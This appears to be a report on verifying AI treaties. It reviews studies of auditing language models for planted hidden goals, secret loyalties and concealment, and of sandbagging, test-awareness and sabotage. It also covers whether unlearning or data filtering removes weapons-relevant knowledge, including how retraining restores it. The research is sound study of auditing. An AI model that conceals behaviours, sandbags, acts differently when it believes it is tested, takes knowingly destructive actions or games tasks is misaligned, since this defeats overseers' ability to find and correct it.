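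Four teams then looked for whatever was wrong with the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages as a customer would, failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual ways of questioning the model. One way of questioning it was to make it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things the model conceals only when answering as the assistant.

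This fits the argument for white-box access, but four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the black-box team. The three winning teams received both the weights and the training data, so their success can't show which of the two mattered. The training data included documents describing the grader's flaws, so these teams had the answer nearly in writing. A state that planted an objective would have a strong reason to remove such documents before handing over its files.

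### Replacing the human auditors

AI agents can play the same auditing game repeatedly, starting afresh each time, whereas people can play it only once because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic described an investigator agent that could chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which the agent confirmed by questioning the model.

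In the game the four teams had played, the agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to settle on an early idea and stick with it. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Ten independent attempts at 13% each would include at least one right answer about three times in four, but something still has to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

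Because agents can repeat a game many times, Anthropic could measure how much each tool helped. Interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning. This is stronger evidence than the human game gave, though it still concerns a single model. Anthropic also cautioned that the results may not be representative, because it developed the agent on the same game it used for testing.

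Anthropic built another agent to hold hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. Without being told what to look for, it found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

One model with one planted goal is a narrow basis for judging these methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to audit, all based on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic or belong to its fellowship programme.

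Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours. Three of them show up in almost any conversation: flattery, self-promotion and encouraging users to become emotionally attached. Others are narrower, such as praising the work of Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally, or turning sceptical of AI regulation when a particular law comes up. The rest include agreeing with users who are wrong, inventing citations, cheating on programming problems that have no solution and withholding information from people who might harm animals. The behaviour closest to a treaty inspector's concern is Secret Loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

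The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on transcripts that showed the behaviour, and others on invented documents that described the model as having it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting and two strengths of concealment make 56 models. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of March 2026, the stronger method reduced confessions from about 51% of test prompts to about 2% in models trained on documents, and from about 9% to about 1% in models trained on transcripts.

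The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under investigation in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool or a closely related pair. At the end of each attempt it submitted ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if another AI model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers made 16 attempts on every model in every set-up, or 896 per set-up.

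Four of the extra tools were black-box techniques. In text completion, the model continues plain text outside any chat. In user sampling, it writes the user's side of a conversation. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. The fourth tool was a set of 50 transcripts of test conversations that Petri, an open-source auditing program, had already held with the model.

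The researchers also made a "scaffolded" version of the first three techniques, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and gives the agent the results. The other five tools were white-box: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, two forms of steering, and an activation oracle, which is a second model trained to describe activations in words.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
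|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Four white-box tools, on average (all except steering towards honesty) | about 38–39% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The figure for the four white-box tools is calculated from the averages that Sheshadri and colleagues give for each type of model. Counting steering towards honesty as a fifth tool makes the figure about 35%, the same as for an agent that could only chat.

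Even the 35.5% success rate for chat alone overstates how well the agent finds most of the behaviours. The agent reliably found the three that appear in almost any conversation, and it found the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. If it nearly always found the first three, it found the remaining ten only about one time in ten. Secret Loyalty is one of those ten, and Sheshadri and colleagues list it among the behaviours that ordinary conversation often fails to bring out.

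### Why the black-box tools did better

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with weaker concealment, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on transcripts with stronger concealment. White-box tools helped only with the easiest type of model.

| Training that planted the behaviour | Concealment | White-box tools (average of five) compared with chat alone |
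|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 6.7 points better (46.9% against 40.2%) |
| Transcripts | Weaker | Within one point (both about 34%) |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Transcripts | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

The best black-box technique had a similar weakness. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in document-trained models 86.6% of the time with weaker concealment and 82.6% with stronger concealment. It suited these models because a model that has learned from documents about itself tends to produce similar text when asked to continue a page. Its overall rate was 58.0%, and each model type makes up a quarter of the benchmark, so it succeeded only about 31% of the time on models trained on transcripts. On the hardest type, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

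User sampling also exploits what a model learned in training. When the agent had the scaffolded version, models that favour Anthropic's researchers wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as such a user and saw the favouritism. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on the document-trained model with weaker concealment and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. No white-box tool helped it find this behaviour.

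White-box tools had one clear success, on the document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation. Using chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 attempts. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features included several about AI governance and regulation, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But with two of the scaffolded black-box tools, it succeeded in 15.

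White-box tools work mainly on document-trained models, probably because such a model has learned a description of its behaviour, which may be partly active whenever the model processes text about itself. A model trained on transcripts has learned a habit, which may leave little trace until the right situation arises. The benchmark's design made detection harder for some of the tools, because the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle were all run on the same 50 general questions, and the agent couldn't choose others. If a model favours Russia only when discussing foreign policy, its activations during a general question may have nothing to do with Russia.

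The result for models with stronger concealment is more surprising. The researchers trained these models to withstand awkward questions, not to hide anything from tools that read activations, yet the white-box tools lost their advantage as well. In a discussion of *AuditBench* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one commenter called this "a meaningful negative update" on using interpretability methods for auditing. Another replied that it counts against the current tools more than against white-box methods in general, since researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible. Both comments seem right, but a treaty signed soon would have to rely on the current tools.

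### Good evidence and wrong guesses

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, checking whether a tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did little to improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often didn't use the tools they had. In two-thirds of the attempts where text completion was available, the agent never tried it. This explains much of the benefit of scaffolding, since the helper model does the work that the agent neglects.

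Some tools also misled the agents. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent then spent its time investigating them. An inspected state could correctly blame the steering for such admissions.

The hardest step was getting from a clue to the right hypothesis. In a model that cheats on impossible programming problems, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the way programming contests specify their inputs and outputs. The agent saw them, asked ordinary coding questions and missed the cheating. It is easy to check whether a clue fits a suspected behaviour, but much harder to think of the behaviour.

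Sheshadri and colleagues expect a more capable agent to narrow the gap. Haiku 4.5 was already a small model when they ran the tests, and a team of treaty inspectors would combine people with much stronger AI. The stronger AI should help where a tool turns up evidence that the agent fails to use. It would help less with models trained on transcripts if the tools find little evidence in them.

The benchmark also does not measure false alarms. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and an agent could succeed even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. That error rate would be unacceptable in a treaty inspector's accusations.

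Planting can also leave unintended marks. In the first version of the benchmark, a fault in the training data caused many models with stronger concealment to add an imaginary user reply after their own answers. The researchers found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments. The new results differ somewhat from those they published in March, when chat alone succeeded about 37% of the time.

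### Why the 2025 result looks different

Interpretability was key to winning in the 2025 experiment but made no difference on average in the 2026 one. The experiments differed in several ways, so the results are less contradictory than they look.

The clearest difference is access to the training data. Anthropic's 2025 agent and the winning human teams could search it, but no tool in AuditBench allowed this. Interpretability may be most useful for suggesting what to search for. For example, an agent that sees a feature related to reward models can search the training data for documents on that subject and find the explanation written out. In AuditBench, an agent with the same clue would only be able to keep questioning a model trained not to confess.

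The 2025 model also resembled the AuditBench models on which white-box tools did best, because its training included documents describing the grader's flaws. If AuditBench had included only document-trained models with weaker concealment, its results would have been mildly favourable to interpretability.

The two games also differed in what auditors had to find. In AuditBench, an auditor wins by describing a behaviour, which anyone who triggers it can do. The 2025 model had dozens of odd habits that served one purpose, and the auditors had to find that purpose. An auditor who sees the model put chocolate in a recipe can't tell from that alone that it is trying to please a grader. Internal evidence should matter more when inspectors have to identify a purpose, as they would under a treaty's hidden-objective clause.

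No experiment has tested these explanations separately by giving agents every combination of weights and training data on both kinds of model. Training data seems likely to be the most important factor, because the 2025 experiments found it key and AuditBench left it out. If so, inspectors who negotiated access to the weights but not to the training data would lack the more useful of the two.

### Later attempts

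Several groups have since tried to do better, mostly on the same 56 models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested the two comparison methods described earlier on these models. The method that compares weights helped mainly with document-trained models, and the method that needs only the scores for possible next words matched it, so once again reading the weights gave no advantage.

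In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made close to 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known planted behaviour. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked. On the AuditBench models, whose behaviours were not in its training data, the adapter raised the agent's success rate to 59%. They reported 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best white-box one. Those comparison figures don't match the corrected AuditBench results, in which scaffolded text completion reaches 58.0%, so the adapter's real lead may be very small.

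Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on an open reconstruction of the 2025 model with the flawed grader. Questioning the model with the adapter revealed 16 of its 52 habits, compared with two without it. Its answers never disclosed that it was trying to please the grader, so an inspector would have learned some of its habits but not its objective.

The adapter also works less well on behaviours that were in the model from the beginning. When the researchers planted a behaviour after training the adapter, the model described it in 22% to 26% of its answers. When the behaviour was already in the model they copied, the figure was 8% to 10%, compared with zero without an adapter. Inspectors would usually face the second case, because the only model they could copy is the one under suspicion. They would also need permission to make and train hundreds of copies of it, which is far more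 access than a probe requires.

Reading the activations directly has done better at revealing a model's purpose. Anthropic (2026) developed natural language autoencoders, in which one language model describes activations in writing and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations match the originals, which encourages informative descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that agents with this tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents without it, and could succeed without the model's training data.

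An article on DEV Community, a site for programmers, gives the success rate as 12% to 15%, compared with less than 3% for agents that had other interpretability tools. That is about the same as the 13% that Anthropic's agent achieved in 2025 with access to the training data, though the conditions may have differed. It is the best sign so far that reading a model's internals can partly make up for missing documents, although the agents still failed more than five times out of six.

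The newest method needs a suspicion to start from. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reasoned that a model which already has a behaviour should learn to show it openly with less training than a model which doesn't. They train the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but allow only a small fraction p of the trainable numbers to change. They then calculate

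> R = e(p) / e(1)

where e(p) is a score for how strongly the behaviour appears after the restricted training, and e(1) is the score when all the trainable numbers can change. A high R at a small p suggests that the behaviour was already there.

Kane and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open Chinese model that sometimes claims to have run computer code when it hasn't. Earlier researchers had found this fault only through a large automated search for prompts. With 5% of the trainable numbers free to change, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, which the same search had not found. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from an ordinary one, using examples that were only related to the planted behaviour. Kane and colleagues had picked those seven models because their planted behaviours showed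 relatively clearly. They did not compare the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

Needing a suspicion to start from is less of a handicap in a treaty inspection than in most audits. An American inspecting a Chinese model, or a Chinese inspector examining an American one, would start with the obvious guess that the model favours its own country's government. Inspectors could prepare examples of each suspected loyalty before they travelled and, for comparison, examples of unrelated behaviours. An objective that arose by accident in training would be harder to guess.

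### What developers have found in their own models

Planted behaviours are artificial, but developers also use these methods on models they are about to release. They publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic's system cards are the most informative on internal evidence.

The most consistent finding is that a model can believe it is being tested without saying so. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, natural language autoencoders revealed cases of this that could not be seen in the model's answers or written reasoning. Anthropic then suppressed the internal representations of being tested and repeated some of its evaluations, including those for deception. According to the system card, this modestly increased certain kinds of behaviour. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi,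 said that the model misbehaves less when it thinks it is being evaluated. He agreed with Anthropic that this had not yet distorted the results much, and predicted that later models would recognise tests more often and mention it less.

Evidence from later models supports the first half of Mowshowitz's prediction. For one of its Mythos models, Anthropic found that suppressing these representations increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in other recent models. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use. Anthropic says the effects on behaviour have so far been modest but considers the trend worth watching closely. However, Sonnet 5 mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did, which goes against the second half of the prediction.

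Internal evidence has also helped to explain behaviour that was already visible. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive while it carries them out, though an observer might attribute them to carelessness. Treaty inspectors would need this kind of evidence to distinguish an objective from a mistake, but it depends on how analysts interpret the model's internal representations.

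Anthropic has also tested whether its audits would catch a model that was working against the company. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a test in which a human auditor and an AI agent examined five models. Three had been trained to sabotage Anthropic, and two were harmless. The auditor identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the others. This is one of the few tests here that could have produced a false accusation, but it involved only five models, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. Treutlein and colleagues claim only that the audit would catch current Claude models if they were overtly trying to sabotage the company.

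Developers draw cautious conclusions about real models. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and put the risk at "very low but not negligible". When Anthropic introduced its auditing agents in 2025, it asked how anyone could rule out serious problems that an audit had missed. It proposed auditing games as a way to estimate how much audits miss, and the AuditBench results suggest that audits can miss a lot.

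*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique posted on LessWrong, praises the card for its honesty about its limits but argues that some of its verdicts are more confident than the methods justify. The critic says that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model never writes down, and that the card underestimates how often the model recognises a test. The evaluators were also largely AI models from the same family as the one under evaluation, so they may have agreed with one another because they shared assumptions. Inspectors from a rival state would avoid at least that last problem if they used their own models as evaluators.

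## Can inspectors show that a model lacks knowledge useful for weapons?

If a model does no better than guessing on several hundred questions about dangerous biology, this result does not show that it complies with the weapons clause, because several kinds of model that break the clause would also score this low. Inspectors need to know why the model failed, and the most informative way to find out is to train a copy of it further and see how quickly its scores rise.

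### Four reasons for a bad score

A model may fail to answer questions about weapons because its developer kept the material out of the training data, or later trained the model to forget it, which researchers call unlearning. The model may also know the answers but refuse to give them, or give wrong answers to questions it could get right, here called sandbagging.

The weapons clause drafted earlier covers any knowledge a model "holds", even if the model refuses to share it or hides it by sandbagging. A model complies if it never learned the material, or if unlearning removed the knowledge rather than just making it harder to reach.

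Each state should respond differently to a few interventions. The table gives the results inspectors would expect, based on the research described below, though none is certain.

| Why the model failed | Prompts that get round refusals | Retraining on unrelated text | Retraining on a few correct answers | Retraining on the subject's literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Still fails | No change | Little change | Improves slowly |
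| Unlearned | Usually fails | Often recovers | Often recovers | Recovers quickly |
| Refuses | Often answers | May start answering | Answers | Answers |
| Sandbagging | May still fail | Unclear | Recovers on the task it was shown | Probably recovers |

Most research on removing dangerous knowledge uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons work but harmless in themselves. The set has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). It has no section on nuclear weapons.

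A model can beat chance on the biology questions without knowing the answers. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The remaining questions still test recall of facts. The weapons clause also covers skills, such as helping somebody work out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing, and a multiple-choice test is a poor measure of those.

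### Training a model to forget

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is a widely used unlearning method. The developer retrains a finished model so that dangerous text produces activations close to a random pattern, while activations on ordinary text stay the same. Afterwards the model does badly on dangerous questions and about as well as before on everything else.

Unlearning usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Łucki and colleagues took a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, and retrained it on as few as ten examples unrelated to the removed subject. Most of the hazardous abilities came back. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning is about as fragile as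 training a model to refuse, because both mainly hide the model's knowledge.

Retraining can also restore knowledge removed by newer methods. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), researchers used another standard method to make a model with 7 billion weights forget the WMDP biology material. The model's accuracy was then 26%, about the same as guessing. After three passes through samples of the forgotten material, it was 51%. Some of that rise could be new learning, because the retraining covered the same subject as the test. The researchers report that their own method prevents the recovery, but *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) gives reason for caution about such claims. It found that the knowledge eventually returned with every method it compared, though at different speeds. After ten passes, a score for how much of the forgotten material could be extracted was 0.999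 for RMU and 0.752 for the most resistant method.

*Distance Is Not Enough* also shows how the choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during retraining, could mislead inspectors. With one common optimiser, none of the models recovered the knowledge, and with another, all of them lost their general abilities. An inspector who had tried only the first would have wrongly reported that the knowledge was gone. To guard against this, inspectors could run the same retraining on a model that they know has merely been unlearned. If the knowledge doesn't return there either, the retraining is too weak to show anything about the model under inspection.

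### Leaving the material out of the training data

The alternative is to remove the dangerous documents before training starts. O'Brien and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens of text. A filter first searched every document for terms connected with biological threats. The stricter version dropped any document with two or more such terms, about 8% of the main training set. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing that went into training.

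The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general knowledge, but scored at chance on the biology questions when the answer options were not shown together. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models for roughly 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique applied after training that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects. Retraining a model on unrelated text and checking whether its scores change is therefore probably the easiest way for an inspector to tell a model that never learned something from one that has been made to forget it.

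Filters miss some material, and models can learn from the little that remains. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English pages containing a few French phrases. They therefore removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Because small models can't learn enough about weapons for a test to show the difference, Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge instead while keeping knowledge of biology intact. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, removing tokens left the model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to training with about 30 times less. Retraining the token-filtered model to match the unfiltered one took 13 times as many tokens as retraining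 a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) steered whatever a model learned from biology articles into a small reserved set of weights during training, then set those weights to zero at the end. In a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of training, against 13 million after RMU. Ordinary filtering did about as well, at 85 to 92 million. Zeroing out reserved weights is awkward for a treaty because, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, one training run can yield two models, one with the dangerous ability and one without, and the developer may keep the complete one for trusted users.

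The latest approach combines filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them once every 50 training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At about a billion weights, this model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered one, while a model that had only been filtered needed 0.10 million.

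| Experiment | Approach | Retraining needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | RMU | As few as 10 unrelated examples, for most abilities |
| Shilov and colleagues (254 million weights, biology) | RMU | 13 million tokens |
| | Filtering | 85–92 million tokens |
| | Reserved weights, then deleted | 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi (1 billion weights, medicine) | Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens |
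| | Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| | Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| | Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |
| O'Brien and colleagues (6.9 billion weights, biological threats) | Filtering | Resisted 305 million tokens, where the test ended |

Estimates of how much retraining it takes to undo filtering range from 0.10 million tokens, about the length of a novel, to more than 305 million. Much of the gap comes from what the researchers measured. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the retrained model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. That unfiltered model was small and had learned its medicine from general educational web pages, so its performance was easy to match. They also searched for the retraining settings that matched it fastest. O'Brien and colleagues used larger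 models and different settings, and measured answers to questions about biological threats. The numbers can therefore be compared only within an experiment. A treaty that required a model to "withstand 100 million tokens of retraining" would mean very little until the parties had agreed on the texts, the settings and the test.

### Looking inside for knowledge a model conceals

Retraining changes the model, and a state may not want foreigners to retrain even a copy. Reading the activations would be less intrusive. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works on models trained to deny something they knew. One model knew a secret word, one followed a coded instruction, and one had learned the sex of its user. A weaker model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret.

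The logit lens and sparse autoencoders both helped the auditor, so some of the concealed knowledge was readable inside the models. When the auditor asked for the secret outright, though, writing the first words of the model's answer worked better. This black-box method and a similar one exposed the coded instruction and the user's sex more than 90% of the time, but almost nothing worked on the secret word.

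According to Cywiński and colleagues, the internal tools fell short because a model asked for its secret can refuse without using it, which leaves nothing in the activations to find. The same would apply to a model that refuses every question about nerve agents as soon as it recognises the subject. Inspectors would have to get the model to work on a task that needs the knowledge, which is hard if it refuses such tasks. A weapons programme's expertise also differs from a secret word because it consists of many connected facts and procedures, so reading one fact out of the activations wouldn't show how much else the model knew.

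A model can also recognise a subject without knowing much about it. Rathi and Radford trained probes to separate medical from non-medical words using models' activations. The probes worked almost as well on models trained with medical content filtered out as on unfiltered models, presumably because unfamiliar words are easy to spot. So if a probe responds whenever a model reads about pathogens, this shows inspectors that the model can recognise the topic, but not that it could help anyone make a weapon.

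Some models conceal knowledge even outside experiments designed to make them do so. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies open Chinese models whose developers train them to censor politically sensitive topics. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they must have the facts. Three techniques increased truthful answers most reliably: leaving out the formatting that marks a conversation, showing the model a few examples first, and retraining it on general examples of honesty. The strongest techniques also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. These results are encouraging for inspectors who suspect that a model knows something. But if the techniques draw nothing out, inspectors can't tell from that result whether the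 model lacks the knowledge or the techniques failed.

### Telling weak models from models that hide their strength

The hardest case is a model built to look ignorant. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran the most direct test of whether auditors could recognise one. One team prepared five models, of which two hid some of their ability and three were honest. Another team, of three or four people, had to say which were which. The tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, computer-security puzzles and noughts and crosses, but not weapons. The first team also gave two of the honest models odd but harmless habits, such as switching between languages, to make false alarms more likely.

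In the first phase, the auditors had a combined 160 hours. They could question the models, read transcripts and use probes, but not retrain them. They classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three honest models, each with more than 90% confidence. They also cleared Cedar, which was underperforming on most of the tests, and wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

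One of the auditors' false alarms was a model called Yew. It was a copy of a small model they had been given as a known honest comparison, with extra layers added that did nothing. The auditors put the chance that Yew was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, at 95%, because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better and took its ordinary mistakes as deliberate. An inspector who arrives convinced that the other side is cheating could easily make the same error.

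In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could retrain the models. For each task, they repeatedly trained the suspect model on one worked example from a stronger model. Cedar's scores jumped, and the auditors caught it. They also cleared one of the three honest models, but still suspected the other two. They wrongly cleared Oak, which was hiding its ability on the security puzzles and which they had correctly flagged earlier. Overall, they judged two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than random guessing.

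| Method | The two models that hid ability | The three honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and varying the prompts | Missed Cedar; raised suspicion of Oak | Auditors flagged all three |
| Deception probes | Clear signal on Cedar, which the auditors didn't trust; no use on Oak | False alarms on two |
| Retraining on one worked example | Restored the hidden ability in both, though the auditors ran out of time to try it on Oak's puzzles | Some gains of about 10 points; auditors still flagged two |

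Varying the prompts did worst. It improved some honest models' performance more than Cedar's, so no threshold could have separated the honest models from the sandbagging ones. The probes did better than the auditors realised, since they gave Cedar high scores across many tasks, but they also responded to a harmless habit of speech in another model. After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders on the two sandbagging models and found some suspicious features, such as ones about making errors and hedging. But in the ordinary model from which both had been made, one of the most active features concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model wasn't refusing anything. An auditor could have taken that as evidence of sandbagging too.

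Retraining was the most useful method. Later analysis showed that, had there been time, it would have raised Oak's score on the security puzzles by about 35 points and would probably have cleared Yew. But it couldn't cleanly separate honest models from those hiding abilities. An honest model gained 10 points on hard science questions, and almost every model became nearly unbeatable at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the moves they had been shown. Retraining on one task also failed to reveal that Oak was hiding its ability on another.

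These figures come from ten models, counting an easier practice round, and one team of auditors. In the practice round, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models, were moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. Taylor and colleagues say the sample is too small to estimate error rates. In the main game, the auditors had to state at least 90% confidence to win, which probably made them readier to accuse. But the rules also made their job easier by barring the first team from training its models to defeat tools that read activations. Earlier research has shown that this is possible, and a state would face no such rule.

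Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers concentrate on bringing out hidden abilities, because retraining did this more reliably than anyone could detect the hiding. This approach suits the weapons clause. If a model answers hundreds of questions correctly after being shown how to answer one, it already had the knowledge, whether it was hiding it or had been asked badly. Inspectors could report what the model can do after brief retraining, and whether that exceeds the agreed limit, without judging whether anyone meant to deceive them. False alarms would also do less damage, because an honest model that gains a few points would not be accused of lying.

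### What happens after the inspectors leave

Even if inspectors are satisfied that a model never learned the forbidden material, somebody could quickly teach it that material the next day. The retraining that O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. They acknowledge that this is a modest amount, since anyone able to run 100 steps of retraining could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the main obstacle may be obtaining the training text. Producing the WMDP questions and accompanying texts cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

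That obstacle would slow down a terrorist group but hardly affect the United States or China, whose weapons laboratories already have the documents and the people who wrote them. Such a state could give a compliant model weapons knowledge whenever it liked, though it would have the least need to, because its scientists already know the subject.

A model can also use knowledge it never learned if someone supplies that knowledge with the question. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology questions along with a passage that contained the answers, and the models did well. Many AI systems can search the web or a collection of files, so a model that passed inspection could be connected to a library of weapons documents without any change to its weights. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the passages, and combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack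 than either method alone. No combination held up when the model was retrained and then asked a question with the passage attached. O'Brien and colleagues add that when dangerous information is easy to search for, the model may add little to what a person could find without it. That seems right for looking up a fact, but less so for a capable model that can combine a hundred papers and explain where an experiment went wrong.

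Some knowledge useful for weapons is also ordinary science that nobody would agree to remove. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier built by O'Brien and colleagues was set to catch 98% of dangerous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. More than half of what such a filter removes is therefore ordinary science. Glarou and Jaggi found that their model lost medical knowledge and, to a lesser extent, biology. A treaty that forbade less would spare more of this science, but a model well grounded in legitimate chemistry and biology could work out some of the missing steps for itself. None of these experiments tested that, because even the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, reasoned far less well than a frontier model.

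### A claim that inspectors could support

Inspectors can't show that a model will never be useful for weapons work. They could estimate how much retraining it would need to exceed an agreed score on an agreed test, much as analysts estimate Iran's nuclear breakout time.

Even this is harder to establish than it sounds. Let T(a) be the number of tokens needed to reach the agreed level by retraining method a. The effort that matters is the smallest one:

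> T = min T(a), over every possible method a

Inspectors can try only some of the methods, so the lowest effort they measure may be higher than T but never lower. This can make a model look safer than it is. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) acknowledges the same limit on a smaller scale. It retrains every model it compares on 50 documents for at most 500 steps. A stronger attack would recover more from all of them, so the test can rank the models but can't measure how robust any one of them is. A treaty would therefore need a wide margin between the effort that inspectors measure and the effort that the parties care about.

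The inspectors' finding might read:

> The model did not exceed the agreed score when retrained on the agreed texts for up to 300 million tokens under each of the agreed settings.

To help interpret the results, the parties could first run the same procedure on models whose history both sides know. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models, so American and Chinese inspectors could each check that the procedure restores suppressed knowledge but does not easily create knowledge that was never there. They would need larger reference models before relying on the results for a frontier model. They would also need to test each model with both a small and a large amount of training. If inspectors train a model on hundreds of millions of tokens of weapons literature and it then passes the test, they may have taught it the knowledge themselves. A small amount of training,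 on a few worked examples or unrelated text, shows what the model already contains, and a large amount shows how far it is from acquiring the rest. Both sides would have to agree on the questions and texts, which could expose what the inspectors' own weapons experts know.

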